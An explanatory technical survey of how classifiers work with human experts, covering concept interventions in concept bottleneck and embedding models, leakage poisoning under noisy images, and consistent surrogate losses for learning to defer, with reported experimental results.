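Influence here is the expected change in the probability of the model's current top label. The system asks about the concept with the highest score, inserts the answer, recalculates the scores and continues until it has used its budget. The researchers choose the weights α, β and γ using a small set of examples held out of training. They report that five questions improved accuracy by 5 to 10 percent over competing methods on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays.

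Setting a separate cost for each concept is useful because different concepts may need people with different levels of expertise. On a chest x-ray, a non-expert can spot a fracture or a support device, recognising an enlarged heart may need a nurse or physician, and some findings require a radiologist.

Because the terms are added together, a concept with no influence on the label can still get a high score if it is uncertain enough. For the Sudoku grids, Skirzyński and colleagues used an earlier rule that multiplies uncertainty by influence and divides by cost, so a concept without influence scores zero.

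They also found that asking more questions can waste effort even when every answer is correct. They required 99 percent accuracy on the grids that the model decided itself. On sharp images, the ordinary concept bottleneck model decided about 80 percent of grids without help, and 88.5 percent once a person had checked every concept in the others. But the net saving, which subtracts the work of checking, was highest at three checks per deferred grid, at 82 percent, and fell to 75 percent when the person checked every concept. It fell partly because the second stage still made uncertain predictions about invalid grids that broke only a few conditions, even when it had the true value of every concept. Results varied a lot between runs.

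All of these rules assume that the expert answers correctly, as does the model in *Learning to Receive Help*, which learns the order in which to ask questions. When a rule weighs possible answers, it uses the model's probability that the correct answer is "yes" as the probability that the expert will say "yes".

Suppose an expert is 60 percent accurate on bill shape and 95 percent accurate on wing stripes. In one photograph, the species depends on the bill shape, which the model is 60 percent sure of. In another, it depends on the stripes, which the model is 70 percent sure of. If the system assumes the expert is always correct, it calculates a gain of 40 percentage points of accuracy from asking about the bill and 30 from asking about the stripes, so it asks about the bill. The actual gains are zero and 25 points. To choose correctly, the system needs to estimate this expert's accuracy on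 each concept, which it can do only from her past answers.

### Training a model to expect help

A model can learn to use interventions better if its training includes them. One common method starts from a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single probability. The extra numbers let other information from the image reach the second stage, which helps when the concepts are incomplete. During training, the method replaces a random quarter of the concept predictions with the true values, so the second stage also trains on corrected inputs.

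*Learning to Receive Help* goes further by simulating a series of interventions during training and penalising the model more for mistakes that remain after it has received help. This can reduce accuracy when no help is available. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) later compared models on the birds and found that, without interventions, this model named the species correctly 73.3 percent of the time, against 76.7 percent for the ordinary concept embedding model. But the model trained to receive help was the best of the existing models once a simulated expert began correcting concepts.

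Training a model with correct concept answers may make it more vulnerable to wrong ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that models which gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones. This is hard to avoid because a second stage that responds strongly to a concept value will do so whether or not the value is correct. A large gain with an oracle expert is therefore a poor reason to prefer a model for use with an expert who makes mistakes.

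In some models, even correct answers can make the final decision worse. Shin and colleagues found that interventions increased the error on the skin photographs when the second stage had learned from predicted rather than true concept values, whichever rule was used to choose the concepts.

Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar problem when software had labelled the concepts in the training data. On a set of skin lesion images, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy from 69 to 84 percent for a model trained on clinicians' concept labels. For a model trained on the software's labels, correcting up to two concepts lowered accuracy from 70 to 60 percent.

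To find out why, they ran interventions on the robots that replaced the model's own concept predictions with the same predictions rounded to "yes" or "no", so no answers changed. For the models with automatic labels, accuracy fell about as much as it did when they put in the true values. The second stage had been relying on leakage, the extra information in unrounded values, and any intervention removed it.

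### Experiments with unsure and wrong answers

Most of these experiments gave the model definite, correct answers. Collins and colleagues studied what happens when people are unsure. In their simplest test, each example contained ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one, and the model had to count the ones, treating each digit as a concept. They replaced the values 0 and 1 with random values up to a distance δ away, and blended each image with the opposite digit to match. At δ = 0.4, for instance, if a digit really is a one, the simulated person might put the chance that it is a one at anywhere from 60 to 100 percent.

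Every such answer still favors the correct value, but models trained only on fully certain values gained much less from interventions, and the loss became severe at δ = 0.6. Some of this loss may be due to the blended images, which were harder to read. Training on moderately uncertain values reduced the loss, even when the amount of uncertainty differed between training and use, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

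Verbal answers add another difficulty because the system has to turn them into numbers. In the original bird data, annotators marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues found that the probability they assigned to "probably" could greatly change how much the interventions helped. The results also depended on which values they spread the doubt over. Someone who is unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed may be certain that it is not rounded. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape discards that knowledge, and in their tests this could substantially reduce the benefit of asking.

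Recording "I can't see it" as "absent" is especially risky, though many experiments on the birds do this. Shin and colleagues tested the practice on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Interventions should have made no difference, but the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern whose wings are hidden still has black wings, and recording "not black" points the model towards other species. A system that asks people about concepts should therefore let them decline to answer, and keep its own prediction when they do.

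Collins and colleagues also used the 4,984 answers from their 89 crowdworkers to examine the order of questions. They simulated an ideal policy that had access to the correct species and each worker's answers, and inserted the most helpful remaining answer at each step. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last answers lowered it. The policy tended to leave certain concepts, including the colour of the upper parts, until the end. No real system could follow this policy, because it requires knowing the species in advance.

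The robot test by Skirzyński and colleagues measures the effect of wrong answers more directly. It compares a perfect expert, a simulated expert who is right 80 percent of the time on every concept, and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) that is given a sharper image and is right about 80 percent of the time on average. The system asks about a robot only when it calculates more than a 20 percent chance that the answers will change the label. The results below are for an ordinary concept bottleneck model with seven concepts, including pointed feet.

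| Who answers | No questions | Up to 1 concept | Up to 3 concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, right about 80% of the time | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

One answer from an expert who was right 80 percent of the time helped, but further answers undid part of the gain. Perfect answers to the extra questions barely helped, which suggests that the model already had most of those concepts right. If so, the imperfect expert would introduce more errors than she corrected. The system kept asking because its rule assumed that her answers were correct.

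The language model was about as accurate as the simulated expert on average, but its answers slightly lowered the score. Its mistakes were concentrated on the knees, where it did no better than chance, and knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting. To confirm this, the researchers swapped only their answers about knees. With up to one question per robot, the language model's score rose to 88.5 percent and the simulated expert's fell to 84.0 percent. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whom to ask about concepts, just as it is for final labels.

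The robots are artificial, and real experts do not make mistakes at the same rate on every concept. The exact percentages may not carry over to real tasks, but the mechanism should apply wherever a model is unsure about one important concept and reliable on the rest.

### Unfamiliar images

An expert's help should be most valuable when an image differs from those in the training data. A scratched or noisy x-ray may confuse a model even though a radiologist can still read it. In the deferral rule, *M*(*x*) falls while *H*(*x*) stays high. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues found that many newer concept models make poor use of an expert's help on such images.

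In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, an intervention replaces a predicted value with a fixed number, such as 1 for "striped". Once the expert has corrected every concept, the second stage receives the same input for a noisy photograph as for a clean one, so accuracy recovers fully. In a concept embedding model, the extra information from the image remains after the correction. If noise has distorted that information, it still makes the second stage's predictions worse, even when every concept is right. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

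They showed this by adding random black and white specks to photographs of birds, animals and faces, and then supplying the true values of randomly chosen concepts. Even with all the concepts corrected, the concept embedding model was significantly less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. They saw similar problems with blurred and low-resolution images. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) cites a second study in which models that let information bypass the concepts did badly on noisy inputs. Its own method limits the bypass by choosing among a small set of fixed formulas for the second stage.

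The remedy that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, called MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the model is unsure. It represents each value of a concept as

*g* + (1 − *H*) × *r*(*x*)

where *g* is a fixed list of numbers that is the same for every image, *r*(*x*) is the extra information from this image, and *H* is the uncertainty of the concept prediction on a scale from 0 to 1 (not the expert's accuracy *H*(*x*)). At a predicted probability of 50 percent, *H* is 1 and the extra information disappears. At 99 percent, *H* is about 0.08 and most of it remains. This works because concept predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images. The training also teaches the second stage to predict the label from the fixed parts alone, so that it has something to fall back on.

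On clean bird photographs, MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model, at 76.5 against 76.7 percent. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, both scored about 74 percent on clean images. Noise in 5 percent of the pixels cut accuracy to 30 percent for MixCEM and 24 percent for the concept embedding model before any corrections. MixCEM's lead was larger when an expert corrected concepts. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, its accuracy after these interventions was up to about 48 percent higher than the concept embedding model's and 41 percent higher than that of the model from *Learning to Receive Help*.

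All of these corrections were true values, so the experiments do not show how MixCEM responds to an expert who also struggles with the noise. The researchers acknowledge that MixCEM may fail to block the misleading information if the image is so distorted that the expert can't identify the concept. If she can still recognise the species, the system can avoid the problem by asking her for the final label, because her answer then replaces the second stage's output.

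## How is a deferral policy learned from an expert's past answers?

The deferral rule compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's, but nobody knows either number in advance. Learning to defer estimates both from past cases, each of which has an input *x*, a reference label *y* and the expert's answer *m*. In the bird example, *x* might be a photograph, *y* "sparrow" and *m* "wren", which would mean the expert was wrong.

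The reference label and the expert's answer should come from different people. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, the label for a chest x-ray is the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert is another radiologist who did not help set it. If she had, she would look more accurate than she is. The training data need not include other information she had, such as the patient's history. The methods in this section use only whether her answer *m* equals the label *y*, so it doesn't matter which wrong answer she gave.

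Training should find the model and policy that together make the fewest errors. Suppose 100 photographs look the same to the model, 60 of them show sparrows and 40 show wrens, and the expert identifies 80 correctly. Answering "sparrow" every time gives 40 errors, answering "wren" gives 60, and deferring gives 20, so the system should defer. Real photographs are never identical, so a neural network has to generalise from similar ones.

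### Why not minimise the errors directly?

To train a neural network, a program calculates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the objective. This doesn't work when the objective is the number of errors, because a tiny change to a parameter usually changes no decisions. The count stays the same until a decision flips, and then it changes by one.

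Other search methods have trouble too. Mozannar and colleagues studied a simple case with two labels, where the model and the policy each divide the data with one straight boundary and some pair of boundaries makes no errors. They proved that even then, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate meaningfully below 50 percent, the rate expected from coin flips. The proof assumes that the complexity classes NP and RP differ, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, the equivalent problem is easy, because linear programming quickly finds a straight boundary that separates two labels perfectly when one exists.

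This is a worst-case result, but the same researchers found an exact method for linear models that works on moderately sized problems. For neural networks, researchers replace the error count with a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that training can lower step by step. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the error count, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

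### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag built the first consistent surrogate loss for deferral with more than two classes. They started from cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The network computes a score for every class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's share, so it falls as that share rises.

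They added one output for "defer" and one term to the loss:

loss = −log *q*(*y*) − [*m* = *y*] × log *q*(defer)

Here *q* is an option's share, and [*m* = *y*] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if she was wrong. When she was wrong, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and any share given to "defer" takes away from the correct class. When she was right, both the correct class and "defer" lead to a right answer, and the loss is lowest when each has half.

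The 100 similar photographs show what the shares settle at. Their total loss is

−60 log *q*(sparrow) − 40 log *q*(wren) − 80 log *q*(defer)

If we move a tiny amount of share from one option to another, then for each unit moved, the loss rises by the first option's weight divided by its share and falls by the second option's weight divided by its share. At the minimum, no such move can lower the loss, so the ratio of weight to share must be the same for all three options. The shares are therefore proportional to the weights, which are 60, 40 and 80. Dividing by their total of 180 gives 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers.

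| Expert's accuracy | Share for "sparrow" | Share for "wren" | Share for "defer" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.44 | Defer |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | Answer "sparrow" |

In general, each class's share is its probability divided by 1 + *H*(*x*), where *H*(*x*) is the expert's chance of being right, and the share for "defer" is *H*(*x*) / (1 + *H*(*x*)). Since all the shares have the same divisor, the system defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable class. This is the optimal rule when asking the expert carries no penalty.

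Mozannar and Sontag also tried giving the first term less weight on examples where the expert was right, to focus a small network's training on the cases she gets wrong. This sometimes improves accuracy, but the loss is no longer consistent. Suppose the expert is right on half of the sparrows and half of the wrens, and the first term has half weight on those examples. The weights are then 45 for "sparrow", 30 for "wren" and 50 for "defer", so the system defers and gets 50 photographs wrong. Answering "sparrow" would have got 40 wrong.

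### An expert who knows only some of the classes

Mozannar and Sontag tested whether the policy could discover an expert's strengths. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and horses. Their simulated expert always classified photographs from the first *k* classes correctly and guessed at random among all ten classes for the rest. The training data contained the expert's answers but not a list of the classes the expert knew. A network trained without an expert got 90.5 percent of the test images right.

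| Classes the expert knows | Expert's accuracy on all images | Expert's accuracy on deferred images | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 73.7% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 37% | 73.7% | 91.5% |
| 5 | 55% | 88.8% | 93.4% |
| 7 | 73% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| 9 | 91% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

If the system had deferred images at random, an expert who knew five classes would have been right on about 55 percent of them. The expert was right on 88.8 percent, which implies that about seven in eight deferred images came from the classes the expert knew. The system classified 71 percent of all images itself and got 95.4 percent of those right, so it also kept images it could classify reliably.

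Unlike the policy, a second system the researchers trained deferred every image that seemed to belong to a known class. It scored only 90.6 percent with five known classes. It had to recognise the class from the photograph before deferring, and it did not use the model's confidence in its own answer.

An older type of loss failed on this test. Mozannar and Sontag adapted the loss of Madras and colleagues to ten classes, and the resulting system never deferred unless the expert knew at least eight of them. By the end of training, the network classified all of its training images correctly, so deferring seemed to have no benefit, but it was still wrong on about 10 percent of new images. One possible remedy is to train the policy on examples that were not used to train the model.

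Real experts rarely have such sharp gaps in their knowledge. Human annotators correctly labeled about 91 percent of cats and 98 percent of horses in the same images, so there is less variation in expert accuracy for the policy to learn.

A policy that reduces total errors can still widen the gap in errors between groups. In another test, the system sorted tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated expert was right 90 percent of the time whether or not a tweet was in African-American English. The model alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 23 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets, while the expert's gap was 3 points. When the system chose between them by comparing separate estimates of their confidence, the model and expert together were 93.2 percent accurate, better than either alone, but the gap was 45 points. With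 the surrogate loss, they were 93.4 percent accurate and the gap was 29 points, still larger than the model's own. Minimising total errors does not penalise such a gap, so a designer who cares about it has to add a constraint.

### Estimating how accurate the expert is

Whether to defer depends only on which option ranks highest. But an estimate of *H*(*x*) is also useful, for example to subtract a deferral cost, to rank cases when the expert has little time, or to warn people how likely her answer is to be wrong.

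The cross-entropy surrogate can be used to estimate *H*(*x*), the probability that the expert is right. If *d* is the softmax share for "defer", then *H*(*x*) = *d* / (1 − *d*). In the sparrow example, 0.44 / 0.56 gives about 80 percent, which is correct. But softmax does not keep *d* below one half. If training overshoots and *d* is 0.6, the formula gives a probability of 150 percent.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an expert who was right 75 percent of the time on five classes of CIFAR-10 and at chance on the other five. The expert's estimated accuracy was above 100 percent on 39.4 percent of the test images. After they capped these estimates at 100 percent, the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was still 7.6 percentage points.

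Their one-versus-all loss replaces the shares with separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bird is a sparrow, whether it is a wren, and whether the expert will be right. Each answer has its own probability between 0 and 1. The loss is still consistent, and it reduced the average gap to 3.0 points. In tests on skin lesions, galaxies and offensive tweets, accuracy was about the same as with the earlier loss, or better.

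The disadvantage is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, although a bird belongs to exactly one species. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the impossible estimates came from treating "defer" as interchangeable with the classes, not from softmax itself. Class probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate number that can be anything from 0 to 1. Any loss of the same general form that treats all the outputs alike has this problem. Capping the estimates at 100 percent does not solve it, since that is still far too high for an expert who is right 75 percent of the time.

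Cao and colleagues' solution, the asymmetric softmax, assigns the classes probabilities that sum to 1 and gives the expert a separate probability. The loss is consistent, and its estimates are always valid probabilities.

### How deferral can make the model worse

A second problem is underfitting, where the model learns the classes less well than it would without the expert. With one expert, the deferral cost λ causes this.

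In the general version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, each option's weight is the highest penalty among the options on that example minus the option's own penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the expert is wrong. Deferring then has the highest penalty, 1.1. The correct class has a penalty of 0, so its weight is 1.1. Each wrong class has a penalty of 1, so its weight is 0.1. With 200 species, the 199 wrong ones have a combined weight of 19.9.

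This greatly reduces the correct class's share. Suppose the photograph leaves no doubt about the species and the expert is right 80 percent of the time. Without a deferral cost, the correct species should get a share of 56 percent. At λ = 0.1, it should get only 18 percent, and wrong species get most of the rest. The correct species still has the largest share, so the loss remains consistent. But the scores are closer together, so a network trained on limited data is more likely to confuse the species.

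According to Liu and colleagues, Narasimhan and colleagues identified this problem in 2022 and avoided it by correcting the deferral decision after training. *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (2024) solved it during training by using the network's intermediate predictions to remove the unwanted weight from the wrong classes.

These repairs do not help when there are several experts. Liu and colleagues showed that underfitting then returns even if asking is free, because every expert who is right adds another term to the loss. With ten experts who are each right 80 percent of the time, the class probabilities are divided by 9 instead of 1.8. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.067 and 0.044, which are much harder to tell apart. To remedy this, the researchers credit only one correct expert per example, the one the network currently scores highest.

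### When a perfect team is possible

Ordinary consistency assumes a model that can learn any pattern, but real models are limited. Researchers have therefore also studied realizable consistency, which guarantees that minimising the surrogate loss will find a model and policy that make no errors together, if any pair of the chosen type can do so.

Mozannar and colleagues showed that the cross-entropy and one-versus-all losses lack this property. Suppose the expert is always right about sparrows, and the model is too simple to recognise both sparrows and the other birds. Ideally, the expert would classify every sparrow and the model would classify the rest. But the term −log *q*(*y*) still penalises the model heavily for not recognising sparrows, so the model uses some of its limited capacity on them.

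They proposed this loss instead:

loss = −2 log( *q*(*y*) + [*m* = *y*] × *q*(defer) )

If the expert is right, only the sum of the two shares matters, so the network can put everything on "defer" without penalty. The new loss can have poor solutions in which training gets stuck, so this is consistent with the proof that finding a good pair is hard.

They could not determine whether this loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) then developed losses with both properties for several experts and, under some further assumptions, for adding a policy to an already trained model.

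### Training together or adding a policy later

In single-stage training, the model and the policy learn together. In two-stage training, the model is already finished and only the policy learns.

If the model is flexible and has plenty of data, it gains little from adapting to the expert. The probability that a photograph shows a sparrow doesn't depend on who else is available to answer, so the best model for the team is also the best model on its own. Joint training can help when the model is too limited, or has too little data, to learn everything well.

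Mozannar and Sontag tested this on artificial data split into two groups. The expert followed the best possible rule for one group, while the model could draw only a straight boundary. A model trained alone had to compromise between the groups. Joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when the loss ignored the model's mistakes on examples the expert got right. With the standard, consistent loss, joint training did no better than separate training.

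A shortage of data has a similar effect. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and an expert who knew five classes, joint training reached 70.1 percent team accuracy, compared with 62.3 percent for two separately trained networks. With all 50,000 images, the figures were 93.4 and 92.5 percent. Joint training needs only one network, which may explain part of its advantage on small data sets. But with 2,000 images it also deferred 64 percent of decisions, compared with 27 percent for the separate networks, so it would be less attractive if each question to the expert had a cost.

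Two-stage training is often the only practical choice. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, point out that retraining a set of large language models together with a policy can be too expensive, and that the models' training data may be private. They also note that when one expert is the best choice for nearly every input, existing two-stage methods may never learn when to use a specialist, because a policy that always picks that expert makes few mistakes. Their method adjusts the training loss for this imbalance. In a test with language models, it used small, cheap models more often where these were good enough.

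### Where the guarantees stand in 2026

By 2026, researchers had losses for one expert that are consistent, losses that also estimate her accuracy properly, and losses that find a perfect team if one exists. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, argue that these guarantees are not enough, because a consistent loss can still train badly. They recommend keeping the two estimates apart:

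loss = −log *p*(*y*) − log *u* if the expert was right, or −log *p*(*y*) − log(1 − *u*) if she was wrong

*p* is the model's probability for each class, and *u* is the estimated chance that the expert is right. With several experts, each has a separate *u*, and the loss averages their terms. For the 100 photographs, the estimates should settle at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 without any rescaling. The system can then subtract any deferral cost from *u* before deciding whether to defer.

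If *p* and *u* come from separate networks, this is essentially the method Raghu and colleagues used in 2019, which predicts the label, predicts whether the expert will be right, and compares the two estimates. Mozannar and Sontag had criticised that method because the model could not adapt to the expert. Montreuil and colleagues add a proof of how well the method works and let the two estimates share most of one network. In their tests on photographs of clothing, sharing raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point. With separate networks, accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a point between one-stage and two-stage training.

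For one expert, the team's error rate provably exceeds the best possible rate by at most √(2 × *e*), where *e* is how far the loss is above its minimum. If *e* is 0.0002, the team is at most 2 percentage points worse than the best possible team. If *e* is 0.02, the limit is 20 points, a much weaker guarantee. The loss here is the average over all possible cases, not just the training examples, so the proof does not establish how much data is needed.

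Every deferral loss in the next table is consistent. Montreuil and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10 with many simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped.

| Training method | Team accuracy with 8 experts | With 32 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates (Montreuil and colleagues) | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Model alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% |
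| Credit for one correct expert (Liu and colleagues) | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| A loss from Mao and colleagues | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Five of the six deferral losses made the team less accurate than the model alone. The remedy from Liu and colleagues prevents the loss from growing with the number of experts, but it lowers the score of every correct expert except the one it credits. In a separate simulation, a rare specialist was never chosen on cases where other experts were also right. The loss from Mao and colleagues depends only on the total share given to right answers, and its correction is weak when that total is small. The model trained with it reached about 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes.

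These difficult conditions were designed to expose such flaws, most of which matter less with a single expert, because one expert can add only one extra term to the loss. The differences were also much smaller with real human answers. When the researchers used 20 human responses to each CIFAR-10 image, the six losses gave team accuracies between 94.6 and 96.2 percent, compared with 89 percent for the model alone. But Mozannar and Sontag put the average annotator's accuracy on these images at about 95 percent, so a system that always deferred to one person would have done almost as well.

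## How can one model defer each concept and the final label separately?

Pugnana and colleagues treat each concept and the final label as separate deferral problems. For the bird task, this gives 113 problems, each with its own predictor and "defer" output. Together, the predictors form a deferring concept bottleneck model.

### One photograph, step by step

At a deferral cost of λ = 0.1, the photograph of the Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow in the grass passes through the model like this:

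1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of numbers that summarises it.
2. Each concept predictor reads those numbers and scores its three outputs. For 107 concepts, "yes" or "no" scores highest, so the model answers. For the other five, "defer" scores highest.
3. The expert answers the five questions, and the system inserts her answers among the model's own, whether or not they are right. There are now 112 concept values and no gaps.
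4. The species predictor reads only these 112 values and scores its 201 outputs. Here the correct species scores highest, so the system names it. If "defer" had scored highest, the expert would have named the species and her answer would have stood.

The concept predictors run in parallel, so the system can ask the expert all five questions at once. But her answer to one question doesn't affect whether the system asks another.

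The species predictor receives only the concept values, not the photograph. It uses them to estimate whether the expert is likely to name the bird correctly, so a blurred photograph affects this estimate only if the blur changes a concept value. The predictor also has no record of who supplied each value.

Asking about concepts before the final label can waste the expert's effort. If the species predictor defers, her answer replaces the species it would have predicted from the concepts. Her five concept answers then affect only the decision to defer, and she has answered six questions when one might have been enough.

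### Adding up the errors

The quantity to minimise is the penalty for a single decision, added up over all the concepts and the final label:

total penalty = sum over all 113 decisions of { [model wrong] if the model answers, or λ + [expert wrong] if it defers }

As before, a square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the expert gets four of the five deferred concepts right, the model gets two of the other 107 wrong, and the species is correct. At λ = 0.1, the total is 2 for the model's errors, 1 for the expert's error and 0.5 for the five questions, or 3.5. If the model without help would have got three of the five concepts and the species wrong, the total would have been 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

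### The training loss

Pugnana and colleagues replace this count with a sum of surrogate losses. If asking is free, the loss is

sum over all 113 decisions of { −log *q*(correct) − [expert right] × log *q*(defer) }

where *q* is the share that the predictor for that decision gives to an output. This is Mozannar and Sontag's loss, added up 113 times. Training therefore needs the correct value of every concept and of the species for each photograph, as well as the expert's answer to every one of those questions.

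If the expert is much better than the model and her time is free, a system trained this way will defer almost everything. To prevent this, Pugnana and colleagues add two requirements: the model should not always defer when the expert is right, and it should not defer when she is wrong. With a penalty of strength λ for violating them, the loss for each decision becomes

−log *q*(correct) − (1 − λ) × [expert right] × log *q*(defer) − λ × [expert wrong] × (sum of log *q*(*k*) over all ordinary answers *k*)

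| Term | When it applies | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| −log *q*(correct) | Always | Giving the correct answer a large share |
| −(1 − λ) × log *q*(defer) | When the expert is right | Deferring, but less strongly as λ rises |
| −λ × (sum of log *q*(*k*)) | When the expert is wrong | Moving share from "defer" to the ordinary answers, including the wrong ones |

This λ is equivalent to the deferral cost in the error count. Suppose the model gives a 55 percent chance that the bill is cone-shaped, and the expert is right about such bills 80 percent of the time. With cross-entropy, the shares settle in proportion to the average weight on each output. At λ = 0.1, "yes" has a weight of 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.57, "no" has 0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47, and "defer" has 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the system asks the expert. At λ = 0.3, the weights are 0.61, 0.51 and 0.56, so the system answers "yes" itself. The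 switch comes at λ = 0.25, the gap between the expert's 80 percent and the model's 55 percent. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses*, show that the same equivalence holds for any number of classes.

The third term also causes underfitting, which affects the two levels of the model unequally. With λ = 0.1 and an expert who is right 80 percent of the time, a 10-point gap between the two most probable answers shrinks to 5.7 points for a yes-or-no concept, but to 1.7 points for a choice among 200 species. The species predictor is therefore much more likely to confuse its top two candidates.

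Pugnana and colleagues also tried Liu and colleagues' remedy, in which the third term rewards only the ordinary answer that currently scores highest. They found no noteworthy difference on artificial data. However, some of those runs used an expert who is always right, which makes the third term zero and the two losses identical, so no difference was possible. Their bird experiments also don't test the problem at the species level, because the simulated expert always names the right species.

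### A derivation that does not quite reach the loss

Pugnana and colleagues say that the loss without a deferral cost follows from maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Suppose a bill is cone-shaped and the expert says so. The system is right whether the model answers "yes" or defers, so the probability of a correct output is *q*(yes) + *q*(defer). Maximum likelihood would maximise the logarithm of this sum.

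The proof replaces the logarithm of the sum with the sum of the logarithms, which is never larger. Raising this lower bound does not necessarily maximise the likelihood. The probability of a correct output is 1 whether "yes" and "defer" have shares of 0.5 each or 0.98 and 0.02. But the training loss is 1.39 for the even split and 3.93 for the uneven one, so training strongly favours the even split, although both splits have the same likelihood.

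The exact likelihood would have given a different loss, −log(*q*(correct) + [expert right] × *q*(defer)). Apart from a factor of two, this is the loss that Mozannar and colleagues proposed for finding a perfect team where one exists. The maximum-likelihood argument therefore motivates the loss that Pugnana and colleagues use, but only their consistency theorem guarantees that it works.

### Why the losses can be added together

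The theorem is that minimising the summed surrogate loss also minimises the summed error count, with or without a deferral cost. Each surrogate was already known to be consistent for a single decision, so the proof only had to show that their sum is also consistent.

Suppose one predictor has parameters *a* and loss *F*(*a*), and another has parameters *b* and loss *G*(*b*). If we can choose *a* and *b* independently, the sum *F*(*a*) + *G*(*b*) is lowest only when *F*(*a*) and *G*(*b*) are each at their lowest. Each predictor then makes the best possible decisions on its own question, so the total penalty is as low as possible. The same is true for 113 predictors.

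If the predictors share parameters, minimizing the sum of their losses may not minimize each loss. Suppose two concept predictors share a single parameter, and one has its lowest loss at 0 and the other at 1. The sum may be lowest somewhere in between, where neither predictor is at its own minimum and neither guarantee applies. A shared network flexible enough to reach both minima at once would avoid this conflict, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a solution.

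Pugnana and colleagues conclude from this that the predictors must not share parameters, and that the concept and species predictors must be trained independently so that mistakes about the species never alter the concept predictors. Independent training usually lowers accuracy slightly but avoids leakage.

*Paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025* (Pugnana, 2025), a short announcement of the work, describes the loss as consistent "under the independence assumption of concepts". Strictly, the addition argument needs separate parameters, but the features themselves can be related. Given only the photograph, the best output for "white belly" is the same whether or not "buff belly" is also on the list. But treating the two as unrelated wastes information once the expert has answered. If she says that the belly is entirely buff, the model should conclude that it is not white, but it keeps its earlier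 prediction for "white belly".

The guarantee may be weaker in the bird experiments, where the researchers weighted the concept losses because many features are rare. If the weights count errors on "yes" cases more heavily than errors on "no" cases for the same concept, training minimises a weighted count of errors, not the unweighted count in the theorem.

### Keeping a shared image encoder

Training 112 separate image networks would take a great deal of compute. Concept bottleneck models normally use a shared encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, but this breaks the rule against shared parameters.

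Pugnana and colleagues avoid the problem in two steps. They first train an encoder to predict either the concepts or the final label, without deferral. Then they freeze the encoder, discard the predictors attached to it, and train new ones with the deferral loss. Because the encoder no longer changes, the new predictors share no trainable parameters. For the birds, the encoder is a standard network called ResNet-34, which they trained to recognise species. Each concept predictor is a small three-layer network on top of the encoder. The species predictor is also a small three-layer network, but it takes concept values as its input.

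Freezing the encoder satisfies the theorem's conditions, but the policy can then be the best possible only given the information that the encoder retains. An encoder trained to name species may discard details that don't help with that task, such as whether grass covers the belly. A concept predictor could need those details to tell whether the expert will be right.

The researchers also tried joint training, which the theorem does not cover. Because deferring is a yes-or-no choice, small parameter changes usually have no effect on which value reaches the species predictor. They therefore used a blend:

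concept value = (1 − *d*) × model's value + *d* × expert's answer

where *d* is the predicted probability of deferring. If the model puts the chance of a cone-shaped bill at 0.3, *d* is 0.6 and the expert says "yes", the blended value is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72. The results were similar to those of independent training. Finding a consistent loss for joint training remains an open problem.

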